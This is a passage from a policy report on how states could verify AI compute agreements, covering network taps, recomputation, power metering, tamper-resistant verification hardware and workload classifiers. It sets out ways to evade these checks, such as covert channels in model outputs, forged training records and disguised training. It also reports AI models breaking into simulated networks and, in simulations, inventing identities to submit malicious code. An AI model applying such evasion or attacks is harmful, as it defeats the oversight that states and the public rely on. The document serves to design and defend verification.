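For the example agreement, the second question is easy because the rule concerns only the size of the run. The fourth is a separate problem because it requires searching outside the declared sites. The first and third are harder than they look, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A cheater will target the weakest check, so if three checks catch 99 per cent of violations and the fourth catches 40 per cent, the whole system catches about 40 per cent.

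Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which they think could eventually answer all four questions by itself. One relies on security features inside the AI chips, as Shavit's scheme does. Two use separate equipment that inspectors attach to the cluster. Network taps record data passing along the cables, and analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on employees, who can report a violation, contradict one another in interviews, or accidentally reveal information to a foreign intelligence service.

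States could start using the human layers of verification soonest, because they need no new technology. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and any of them might have noticed a large secret run. The report suggests that companies regularly send staff to an office secured by the inspectors, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. It is hard to say how well this would work against a government that confined the secret to a few loyal people. The method will become less effective as AI does more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about a run.

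The attached equipment has the advantage that inspectors could add it to chips companies already own. Its makers could also design it for security, whereas AI chips are designed mainly for speed.

### Recording what passes through the cables

Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a network tap can sit at the edge of a data centre, where it records what enters and leaves, or inside, where it records what the machines send one another. The internal traffic is more informative about training, because thousands of chips have to repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights.

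Tapping traffic inside the cluster is also much harder. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single server's connection carries around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips carry about ten times as much, and tapping them would mean modifying some of the most advanced and secretive hardware in the industry. At these rates, a tap could keep only random samples or hashes. Nobody has yet worked out how to use such records to show that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

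Hashing at least keeps the operator from altering its records later without detection. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft circulated for criticism, proposes to capture everything and audit random samples afterwards. In the example agreement, taps would hash the traffic during the 100 days and the verification body would receive the hashes as they are made, while the company stores the traffic itself. The hashes commit the company to that data before it knows which parts the body will check. Months later, the body chooses a few hashes, and the company brings the matching data into a secured facility, where computers confirm the match and examine the contents.

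*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that fingerprints traffic at the edge of a data centre. An operator can hide messages in ordinary traffic, either in the fields of each packet that the sender can fill in more or less freely or in the timing of the gaps between packets. To prevent this, the device overwrites the free fields with random numbers, holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

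Neither side could be allowed to choose the random numbers, because the numbers could also carry a code. Each side's machine therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The operator must also be sure that the inspectors' equipment sends out only hashes, not secrets. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything on the fibre that leads to the inspectors. Each side can check the other's processors in this way without trusting them.

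The overhead looks modest. The team considered a data centre with 100,000 H100-generation chips, all answering customers' questions at full speed. On deliberately wasteful assumptions, the operator would have to store about 1,260 million gigabytes of outgoing data a year. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. Packets would be delayed by roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds. The operator would also have to send its answers in larger pieces, because inspectors could guess the contents of a very short message by hashing every possibility. Sending ten word fragments at a time would be enough to prevent this.

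The design has had little testing. The team ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of one typical data-centre link. Nobody had yet tested the complete device in hardware, although most of the components already exist and stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades.

The design also leaves one large leak, because a language model's answers vary slightly for innocent reasons and an operator could use that variation to send hidden information. The team estimates the capacity of this channel at 0.1 bits per word fragment. A cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could therefore leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. An operator that signaled by faking hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day.

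The team designed the device with clusters that serve customers in mind, so it fits the example agreement imperfectly. At a training site, it would mainly show what data went in and whether a second model came out. A company that trained a secret model and kept it in the building would escape this check. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* therefore treats hashing as one part of a system that also needs recomputation, protection against hidden channels, and memory wipes. Baker and colleagues describe one way to check a cluster's memory, which is to fill it with data and ask for the data back. If the cluster can return all of it, the memory had no room for anything else.

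### Repeating part of the run

Inspectors can check whether the declared work happened by having part of it recomputed. Suppose the company saves a checkpoint every hour, which divides the 100-day run into 2,400 segments. The inspectors pick 24 of them, or 1 per cent. For each one, a separate set of machines loads the checkpoint from the start of the hour, feeds in the recorded data and trains for the same number of steps. The machines then compare their new weights with the company's next checkpoint. At the original efficiency, 1,000 H100-equivalents could repeat all 24 segments in 30 days.

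If the company had faked a tenth of the segments, the sample would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The sample would be much less likely to catch a company that had joined the records of two different runs, because only the segment containing the join would be wrong. To find it, inspectors would need a test that takes less computation and that they could apply to every segment, such as a search for abrupt jumps in the weights.

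The repeat takes place in what Shavit calls a trusted cluster. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verification body supplies the machines and guards them against tampering, while the company controls what leaves the building. The building has no outside network connection, and the company can search anyone who leaves, block radio signals and restrict the output to a few characters, such as "pass" or "fail". The inspectors learn whether the record was accurate but never see the weights. This arrangement provides the third party that Coe and Vaynman thought might resolve the conflict between openness and security, but physical controls replace much of that party's discretion.

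Repeating an honestly reported computation will not give exactly the same result. Computers round the numbers they store, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A machine that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and adding 100 would then give 101. AI chips split large sums among thousands of small processors and use low precision to save time, so these differences occur constantly.

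*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why rerunning a computation can give slightly different results. Sometimes the order of addition is unpredictable, because the processors add their results to a shared total as they finish. In other cases the order is fixed but depends on the software, the type of chip or how the program divides the work. Inspectors can eliminate this second kind of difference if the operator records every setting and they reproduce it. But a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips may have to divide the work differently from a cluster of 30,000. In training, each step also starts from the result of the last, so small differences accumulate, and inspectors have to keep the segments they rerun short.

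Inspectors therefore need a tolerance. Shavit builds on a test that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model. A segment passes if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a limit ε, which depends on the rounding noise and the number of steps. To set ε, engineers can repeat honest segments many times, measure the distances between the results, and choose a limit just above nearly all of them. They also have to confirm that known methods of cheating produce distances above ε. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments the innocent variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, though researchers have run only a few such tests.

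Even a good limit will sometimes produce a false alarm. If the body checks 24 segments in each of 100 runs a year, it performs 2,400 tests. A limit that wrongly rejects one honest segment in 100 would cause 24 false alarms a year, while one that rejects one in 10,000 would cause about one every four years. A looser limit would reduce false alarms but leave more room for hidden messages. *A system overview* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if members treated every software fault as a violation, but also that a cheat could pass off a real violation as a fault. The draft proposes that states agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, with increasing disclosure until they establish the cause.

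Engineers can also try to remove the variation. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results each time, apparently with little loss of speed, and uses it for a leading model. If such methods become normal, inspectors could demand an exact match, which would stop most of the leakage through a model's answers.

A match still does not prove that the company used the record it handed over. Baker and colleagues describe a program that is presented as training a model but only copies finished weights out of its supposed training data. Inspectors who ran it would get exactly the declared result. To make such forgery harder, inspectors could require the company to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate, and to fix a random order for the data before training begins. They could also test whether each checkpoint performs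 unusually well on the data it was just trained on, as a genuine one should.

These rules fit the older style of training, in which a developer assembles the data in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model often produces its own data by attempting tasks and receiving scores, so the developer cannot commit to the data at the start. This gap is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, but they treat defences against forgery as an unfinished research problem.

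### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Recomputation can confirm that the declared run took place, but the company might also have trained something it didn't declare. To rule that out, inspectors need to compare how much computing the site could have done with how much they can explain. Meters on each server can measure how long the chips were busy, but they can't directly measure how much computing the chips did, because an AI chip may run at anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its peak speed, depending on the job.

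Inspectors could confirm the declared run and still miss a secret one. Thirty thousand chips working for 100 days provide 3 million chip-days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the confirmed run of about 10^26 operations would have used all of them. But a skilled company might reach 50 per cent, in which case the run needed only 2.4 million chip-days. The other 600,000 would be enough for a secret run of about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the total at which the European Union's extra duties begin.

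If the verification body assumes that companies use 40 per cent of their chips' maximum speed, a company that runs faster could use the time it saves for undeclared work. If the body assumes 50 per cent, it will ask an honest company that reaches only 40 to explain a fifth of its computing time, and the company will have no other work to show for it. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best speed a company could realistically reach and helping slower ones to reach it. That would shrink the margin but not remove it. A company could also pad its declared program with pointless operations, or claim to have run the same job twice.

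More detailed measurements might narrow the gap further. Different jobs draw power in different patterns, so inspectors could compare the pattern at the site with the one expected from the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to the electric current that feeds Nvidia's H200 chips. Its recordings cover training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work. Some include training hidden inside what was supposed to be customer service, which is close to the deception inspectors would face. A determined state could go further and shape its power use to imitate an innocent job.

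Baker and colleagues conclude that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error, but *A system overview* describes such totals as too crude to catch covert development. This criticism is strongest when an agreement limits what a model may do or how people may use it. The example agreement limits only undeclared computation, so a total with a known margin of error is useful evidence. However, the same margin will become more dangerous as training methods improve.

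### Proofs without a trusted room

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could in principle replace the trusted cluster. The company would prove mathematically that a particular program, run on the secret data behind a given hash, produced a given result. Anyone could check the proof without learning anything else about the data, so inspectors would not have to handle the weights.

The main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs is the amount of computation needed to produce them. In 2023 Shavit judged that they were too inefficient for the largest training runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that performance has improved a good deal since then, but the proofs require computations that give exactly the same result every time, so the rounding problem must be solved first. *A system overview* treats zero-knowledge proofs as the second choice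 until they mature.

That draft also sets a target for the entire verification system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. This gives a rough idea of how much more efficient proofs would need to become. If proving a computation took ten times as much work as doing it, proving the complete example run would need the equivalent of 300,000 chips for 100 days. Proving a random 1 per cent of the run would add 10 per cent to the run's computation, but at a thousandfold overhead even that sample would take ten times as much computation as the run. Proofs also don't solve the accounting problem, because even a perfect proof of the declared work doesn't show what the other chips were doing.

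### The Oxford plan and the first pilots

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and a large team led from the University of Oxford, proposes combining several of these methods. The team would install narrow-purpose devices in data centres to record commitments to the work, and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for the checks. This keeps Shavit's division between a record and a later test but moves the recording from the AI chips to dedicated equipment. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed could serve as one such device. It also removes the need for either side to trust the other's processors.

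The Oxford team tested its plan against four pessimistic assumptions: developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss, better methods would quickly reduce the compute needed for a given ability, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and the agreement would cover that work too. Even under these assumptions, the team expects that states could verify rules on computation in data centres after about five years of serious effort, though it says they could not do so with what existed when it wrote. Detailed rules on AI inside mobile weapons would remain very hard to verify, because no army will let a rival examine its weapons.

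Some checks already work between parties that do not expect to attack each other. They use confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that hides data even from the machine's owner and signs a statement about which program ran. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They agreed on the code, ran it on private data from more than one organisation, and saw only the results. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method widely now for commercial models, but would not count on it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

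Engineers had begun testing the stricter methods by 2026. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects in their builders' own words. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a recomputation system on a rack of H200 chips, with network taps and a method for checking a model's answers that allows for harmless variation. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. The description gives no results from either project, and a few racks are a very small trial for a system that would have to cover tens of thousands of chips. But attacks by an independent team provide a kind of evidence the field has mostly lacked.

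In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary. They find that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that authorities and companies in both countries would have to help decide which are practical. They also discuss how the two countries could develop the tools in a way both would trust.

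The table sets out roughly how far the methods had come for the example agreement.

| Claim | Evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The site holds 30,000 AI chips | Inspectors count them and check serial numbers | Possible with existing methods, if the state grants access |
| A finished model got a certain result on an agreed test | Confidential computing | Demonstrated between cooperating organisations; Harack doubts it would withstand a great power |
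| The declared run took place as recorded | Recomputation on a trusted cluster | Limited experiments; no complete defence against forged records |
| The site did no other large training run | Network taps, power measurement and accounting | Designs and small pilots, with wide margins of error |
| All large computing at the site obeyed detailed rules, with secrets safe from a rival state | Dedicated devices and a mutually verified data centre | About five years of serious effort, in the Oxford team's estimate |

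If an agreement had begun in December 2026, its inspectors could have counted chips, read power meters and interviewed staff. They could have detected a site with twice the declared number of chips, but probably not a company that used a fifth of its capacity for undeclared work.

### A verified run can still produce a dangerous model

All these checks concern how a model was trained. Even if every one of them succeeds, and the verification body confirms that the company trained one model with 10^26 operations on the data it declared, the model might still be able to help someone build a biological weapon. Shavit notes that the known relationships between compute and performance do not reliably predict which abilities a model will have. Similarly, Baker and colleagues note that a rule may still miss the danger the states had in mind, even if inspectors establish beyond doubt that a model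 used fewer than a certain number of operations or scored below a certain mark.

States could widen the agreement to have the trusted cluster test the model as well. The company would then have a reason to learn the questions in advance. Harack compares this to teaching to the test, and argues that the inspectors' questions need as much protection as the company's weights. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may also contain such knowledge. The same sealed facility could protect both the questions and the weights, but it would not improve the test, and Baker and colleagues describe existing methods of measuring AI risks as limited.

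The model can also change after the inspectors have checked it. A developer can retrain a large model for a new purpose with a small fraction of the original compute, far below any threshold in the example agreement. Someone who steals the weights can copy them without leaving a trace and, as Shavit points out, run them on consumer hardware, which the agreement deliberately exempts.

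## Can rival states trust verification hardware in or beside the chips?

Some checks on declared training would depend on devices inside the operator's own building. In Shavit's scheme, for example, the AI chips themselves keep the logs. The operator has physical access to the chips and may want to falsify those logs. The rival state may have designed the chips and could have built in a hidden way to spy. Two rivals can rely on such a device only if it is secure against both the owner and the maker.

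### What a chip can report about itself

Nvidia fuses secret cryptographic keys into each H100 during manufacture. The chip uses them to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot blocks any firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. The chip can then sign a statement about its identity, configuration and operating state, a process that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls hardware attestation. Inspectors would send the chip a new random number to include in the signed statement, so that the operator couldn't reuse an old statement. They would then compare the reported firmware with the version the states had approved.

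Confidential computing, which OpenMined and its partners used in their demonstration, extends attestation to the programs that a chip runs. An auditor who receives the code, the data and the chip's signed record of them has evidence that the software ran as claimed, according to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). But the owner can still run other software without such a record. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's version also could not cover a job spread over many servers, though the company had suggested that a later generation would.

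Chips could also meter their own work. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that engineers built these counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. They might be good enough for a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but Ansari considers them the weakest kind of meter against an owner who wants to cheat.

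A chip's location is easier to check, because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Measurements from several servers narrow down where the chip could be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

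All this evidence depends on the key staying secret. An owner who extracted it could use another machine to impersonate the chip, even if the chip were in a different country. Nvidia designed its protections mainly to stop cloud customers from accessing each other's data. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, these protections do not protect the chip from physical attack, and a state that owns a chip can take as long as it needs to dismantle it.

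### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most developed answer is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, much simpler computer called a guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, can read all data and instructions passing in either direction, and signs the claims that leave the enclosure. Because it can be much slower than the AI chip, engineers can keep it simple enough for outsiders to examine. They can also publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

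In the example agreement, 30,000 such devices might work as follows:

1. The company declares which chips will work together. Their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, so that chips outside the group cannot read the traffic.
2. During the run, each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations. It might also repeat a small part of the work to check that the chip is behaving as it should. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a leading Nvidia chip for this purpose.
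3. The processors combine their counts without counting any work twice.
4. They produce one signed statement, for example that the run used less than a certain number of operations. The inspectors never see the weights, the code or the exact total.

The device would thus do the job of Coe and Vaynman's third party. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fastest links between chips would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's. They guess that companies would normally accept an extra cost of roughly 1 to 2 per cent, or 5 per cent if regulations required it.

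The enclosure that protects the chip can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure, like an IAEA seal, shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. A tamper-responsive enclosure also reacts to tampering. Its walls might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if anything cuts it, with a battery to keep the sensors running when the power is off.

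When the sensors detect a break, the device erases its secret keys. The AI chip may still compute, but it can no longer sign statements, and inspectors will want to know why the statements have stopped. Designers could also have the enclosure destroy the chip, which would add enforcement to verification. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

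Building such an enclosure is difficult because a leading AI chip gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Engineers could design an enclosure for a whole rack sooner than one for a single chip, but one of the rack's many chips would soon need repair, requiring someone to open the enclosure. An attacker who got through the wall would also reach every chip in the rack.

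Companies already sell sealed devices that protect other organisations' cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under the US government's standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they don't know how much it would cost to repeat the attack on each further device.

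The cost of opening each enclosure matters because a state can't hide a training run on thousands of chips by opening just one. Ansari argues that even states with specialised laboratories could not afford to probe or alter thousands of chips one by one. On this view, an agreement doesn't need a perfectly tamper-proof device if attacks leave traces that inspectors can find later. Ansari considers it more serious that a state might corrupt the design or the factory, because that would put the same fault in an entire production run.

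### Building a device that both sides believe in

Suppose an American company supplied the devices for clusters in China. The Chinese government would worry that the devices secretly sent out data or could disable the chips in a crisis. The American government would worry that Chinese engineers, with plenty of time and full access, would find a way to make the devices report false information. If a Chinese company supplied the devices for American clusters, the two governments' worries would be reversed.

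*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers several remedies. The simplest is to publish the design and let each side's experts study it. Engineers could then compare the design with detailed scans of finished chips. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security hardware. Existing commercial products are less suitable because their makers planned for weaker attackers and were rushing to sell them.

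Experts can study a design for years and still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They therefore suggest that the two sides might design some parts together from the beginning and justify every choice to each other. An engineer who wanted to plant a weakness would then need a convincing innocent reason for it. Joint design would help most with the enclosure, because walls and sensors have no equivalent of the mathematical proof that a processor's logic meets its specification.

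If the two sides can't work together even that far, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be little use unless the other had it too. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Other countries could trust the result if they believed the two blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie think the duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price, which they don't consider prohibitive.

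Pairing has a drawback that matters for a narrow mandate. If a mismatch locks the chip, either side can stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk of sabotage in a note. For the example agreement, the devices could instead withhold their signature when their answers differ, and the company could keep working while inspectors investigated.

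Each bloc could instead build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give the builder a clear incentive to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not do the same with the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a mechanism in it for restricting the rival's chips.

### What a test of one device in 1,000 would catch

Even if both sides trust the design, a factory might build something else. Aarne and Petrie would lock some of the manufacturing machines to the approved design, so that changing it would require permission from a representative of the international body. Each bloc would keep someone on site, and cameras would monitor the work. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, with processors assigned to testing sites at random. The finished devices would ship in tamper-evident packaging. Customers would receive a random selection,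 so a state that had corrupted a batch could not arrange to buy it.

Testers would also examine about one in 1,000 finished devices much more closely. They would try to make each one misbehave, check that it reacted to tampering, and compare detailed images of its chip with the design. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, each would have a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping the sample. By the same arithmetic as in Shavit's chip inspections, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

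| Compromised devices | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 4,600 | 99% |
| 30,000 | Almost certain |

To have a 99 per cent chance of catching a batch of only 1,000 compromised devices, testers would have to examine about one device in 220. These figures also assume that testers recognise every compromised device they examine. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 by testing one device in 1,000 would fall from 63 to 39 per cent.

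Sampling therefore suits the example agreement, since hiding another run as big as the declared one would take about 30,000 compromised devices. It would do much less to protect the company's model. As Aarne and Petrie note, a thief may need only one compromised device to extract the weights, and the sample would almost certainly miss it. Sampling would also miss a weakness in the approved design, because every device would share it and still match the blueprint.

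Owners can tamper with devices after delivery too, so inspectors would need a register of who holds each one. They could visit sites at random to look for signs of tampering, and ask owners to explain any period when a device was switched off. Between visits, cameras could watch the racks from positions that reveal nothing about the computation. Nuclear safeguards already involve much of this, and a verification body could do it with fairly ordinary equipment.

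### How much of this exists

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related mechanisms, seven of them for enforcement, by how soon governments could use them. The table lists the main monitoring and verification methods. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is closer to being usable than a secure one.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Deployable now: working systems or prototypes exist | Physical inspection, power monitoring, cloud companies' records, trade data, recognising AI training in cooperative data centres |
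| Near term: needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by signal delay, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, attestation with existing commercial features |
| Needs research and development: plausible, but no working prototype | Metering on the chip, confidential computing for governance, proofs of training, flexHEG claims, attestation that could resist a state |
| Speculative: no clear way to build it | A cryptographic lock that opens only when several parties approve a training run |

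Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including metering on the chip and proofs of training, are also the least mature. The main exception is physical inspection, which is both ready and well suited to a treaty. Ansari based these ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret work may have gone further, since Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of advanced US government projects on hardware security.

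Computer engineers who have looked at the problem also see large gaps. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which reports on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list resistance to well-resourced attackers and privacy for the chips' owners as open problems. They also warn that badly designed mechanisms could give governments a new means of surveillance.

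### Adding devices to old chips or redesigning new ones

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip itself would give the best protection, because an attacker would find it very hard to separate the two or alter the signals between them. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips were no longer useful for the most advanced training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the new chips would have replaced the old ones in frontier training between 2030 and 2034.

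A separate device could arrive sooner. Engineers could plug it into a spare slot in a server, or build it into a replacement for the network card that connects the server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already fits its own network cards to some Nvidia systems, so this swap is practical. Traffic between servers has to pass through the card, which makes it harder for the owner to feed the device false data. Chips in the same server can exchange data over faster links that bypass the card, but a run on 30,000 chips could not avoid the network.

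Added devices would also work with chips from different makers. This matters for an agreement with China, which cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. But an owner can detach an added device more easily than a built-in one, and somebody has to guard the chip and the device until they are inside an enclosure.

Software and firmware are the quickest option, but they inherit the chip's existing weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne think that software backed by confidential computing could serve for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. They see it as a stopgap between rival states, to be combined with seals, extra sensors and the work of intelligence agencies.

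An agreement would also have to cover millions of chips that lack suitable security features. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think measurements outside the chip might work for these, but leave open whether they always would. Where measurements would not work, they propose that operators switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. They compare eight proposals for AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include on-chip mechanisms. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed avoids the problem of missing security features because it does not rely on the chips.

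### AI models that can break into networks

A physical attack has to be repeated on each device, but a single software flaw may expose all of them at once. AI systems have recently become much better at finding such flaws. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

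The institute built the new network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way in. The models began on a machine with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrator control over the research systems. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

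The test conditions helped the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to intrusions. AISI had turned off one set of Windows security features because they worked badly in the simulation, and the systems had only patches from before September 2026. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

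Other evidence is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but not in fully hardened targets. Before the model's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

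Unlike a company network, a guarantee processor does one job, and its designers can keep it small enough to check line by line. The AISI result is therefore no evidence that a model could break into one. The result is more worrying for the offices of the verification body, which would probably have an ordinary network. An intruder there could learn the location of every declared cluster, or alter the evidence before the body reported it to member states. At $168 a run, a state could make almost 6,000 attempts for $1 million. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the calculation of risk for every organisation.

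The system for updating the devices would be an especially valuable target. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install new firmware about every three months. Anyone who could approve a false update could change all the devices at once without damaging the enclosures that inspectors check. The states could reduce this risk by keeping the signing keys on machines with no network connection and requiring each bloc to sign every update.

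Open designs need similar care. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra invented identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects, without touching any real systems. A project that accepts contributions from strangers would be a poor source for treaty equipment unless both sides examined every change before it went into a device.

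The verification body can also avoid relying on any single system. If it sent the raw evidence to every member, as the test-ban organisation does, an intruder would have to alter every copy. An attacker who broke into the devices would also be unable to change the evidence from power readings and physical inspections. Repairs would be harder to arrange, because both governments would have to examine and sign new firmware once someone discovered a flaw, and either could delay it. The models in AISI's test, by contrast, typically needed less than two days to break in.

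## Can AI systems do the inspecting?

A verification body could use AI systems to sort large volumes of monitoring data, classify what a cluster is doing, and read secret material to answer one agreed question about it. Sorting and classifying can rely on measurements such as power use. By reading a company's data or code, an AI system could check compliance with rules that sensors can't, and the inspectors would learn only its answer.

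### Sorting the records

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that inspectors will screen millions of computing jobs a day, even if they check only a sparse random sample. If a person needed ten minutes for each record, reviewing a million records a day would take about 21,000 inspectors working eight-hour days. Software would have to do most of the sorting and pass on only the records that looked odd. False alarms at this stage do little harm, as long as a person or a recomputation test examines the record before the body reports anything.

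AI companies already sort sensitive data in this way. Anthropic's Clio system analyses how customers use the Claude models and shows staff only high-level summaries. According to *A system overview*, Clio catches coordinated misuse, but Anthropic does not let Clio's findings trigger automatic penalties.

### Training or something else?

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a cluster is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) separates AI work from other computing, and then training from the later stages of a model's life. In the example agreement, classification could test a company's claim that the undeclared chips at its site are only serving customers.

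Training leaves physical traces. A finished model processes text by passing it forward through its layers. During training, the computer must also work backward through the layers to calculate how to correct the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier built from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. None of the readings contains any part of the model or its data. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

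The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the classifier in response. Its accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent on unfamiliar disguises, but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the person designing the disguise had studied the classifier's inner workings. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips. This is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips, but the largest test used only eight.

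The readings also pass through software that the chips' owner controls, so the owner could replay old readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the hardware signs the readings and protects them from tampering.

Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished between training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data.

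They also tried four disguises, testing each against a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers had designed the rule with that disguise in mind. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. At 69 per cent, a company would need more than three times as many chips, or more than three times as long, to finish the same run.

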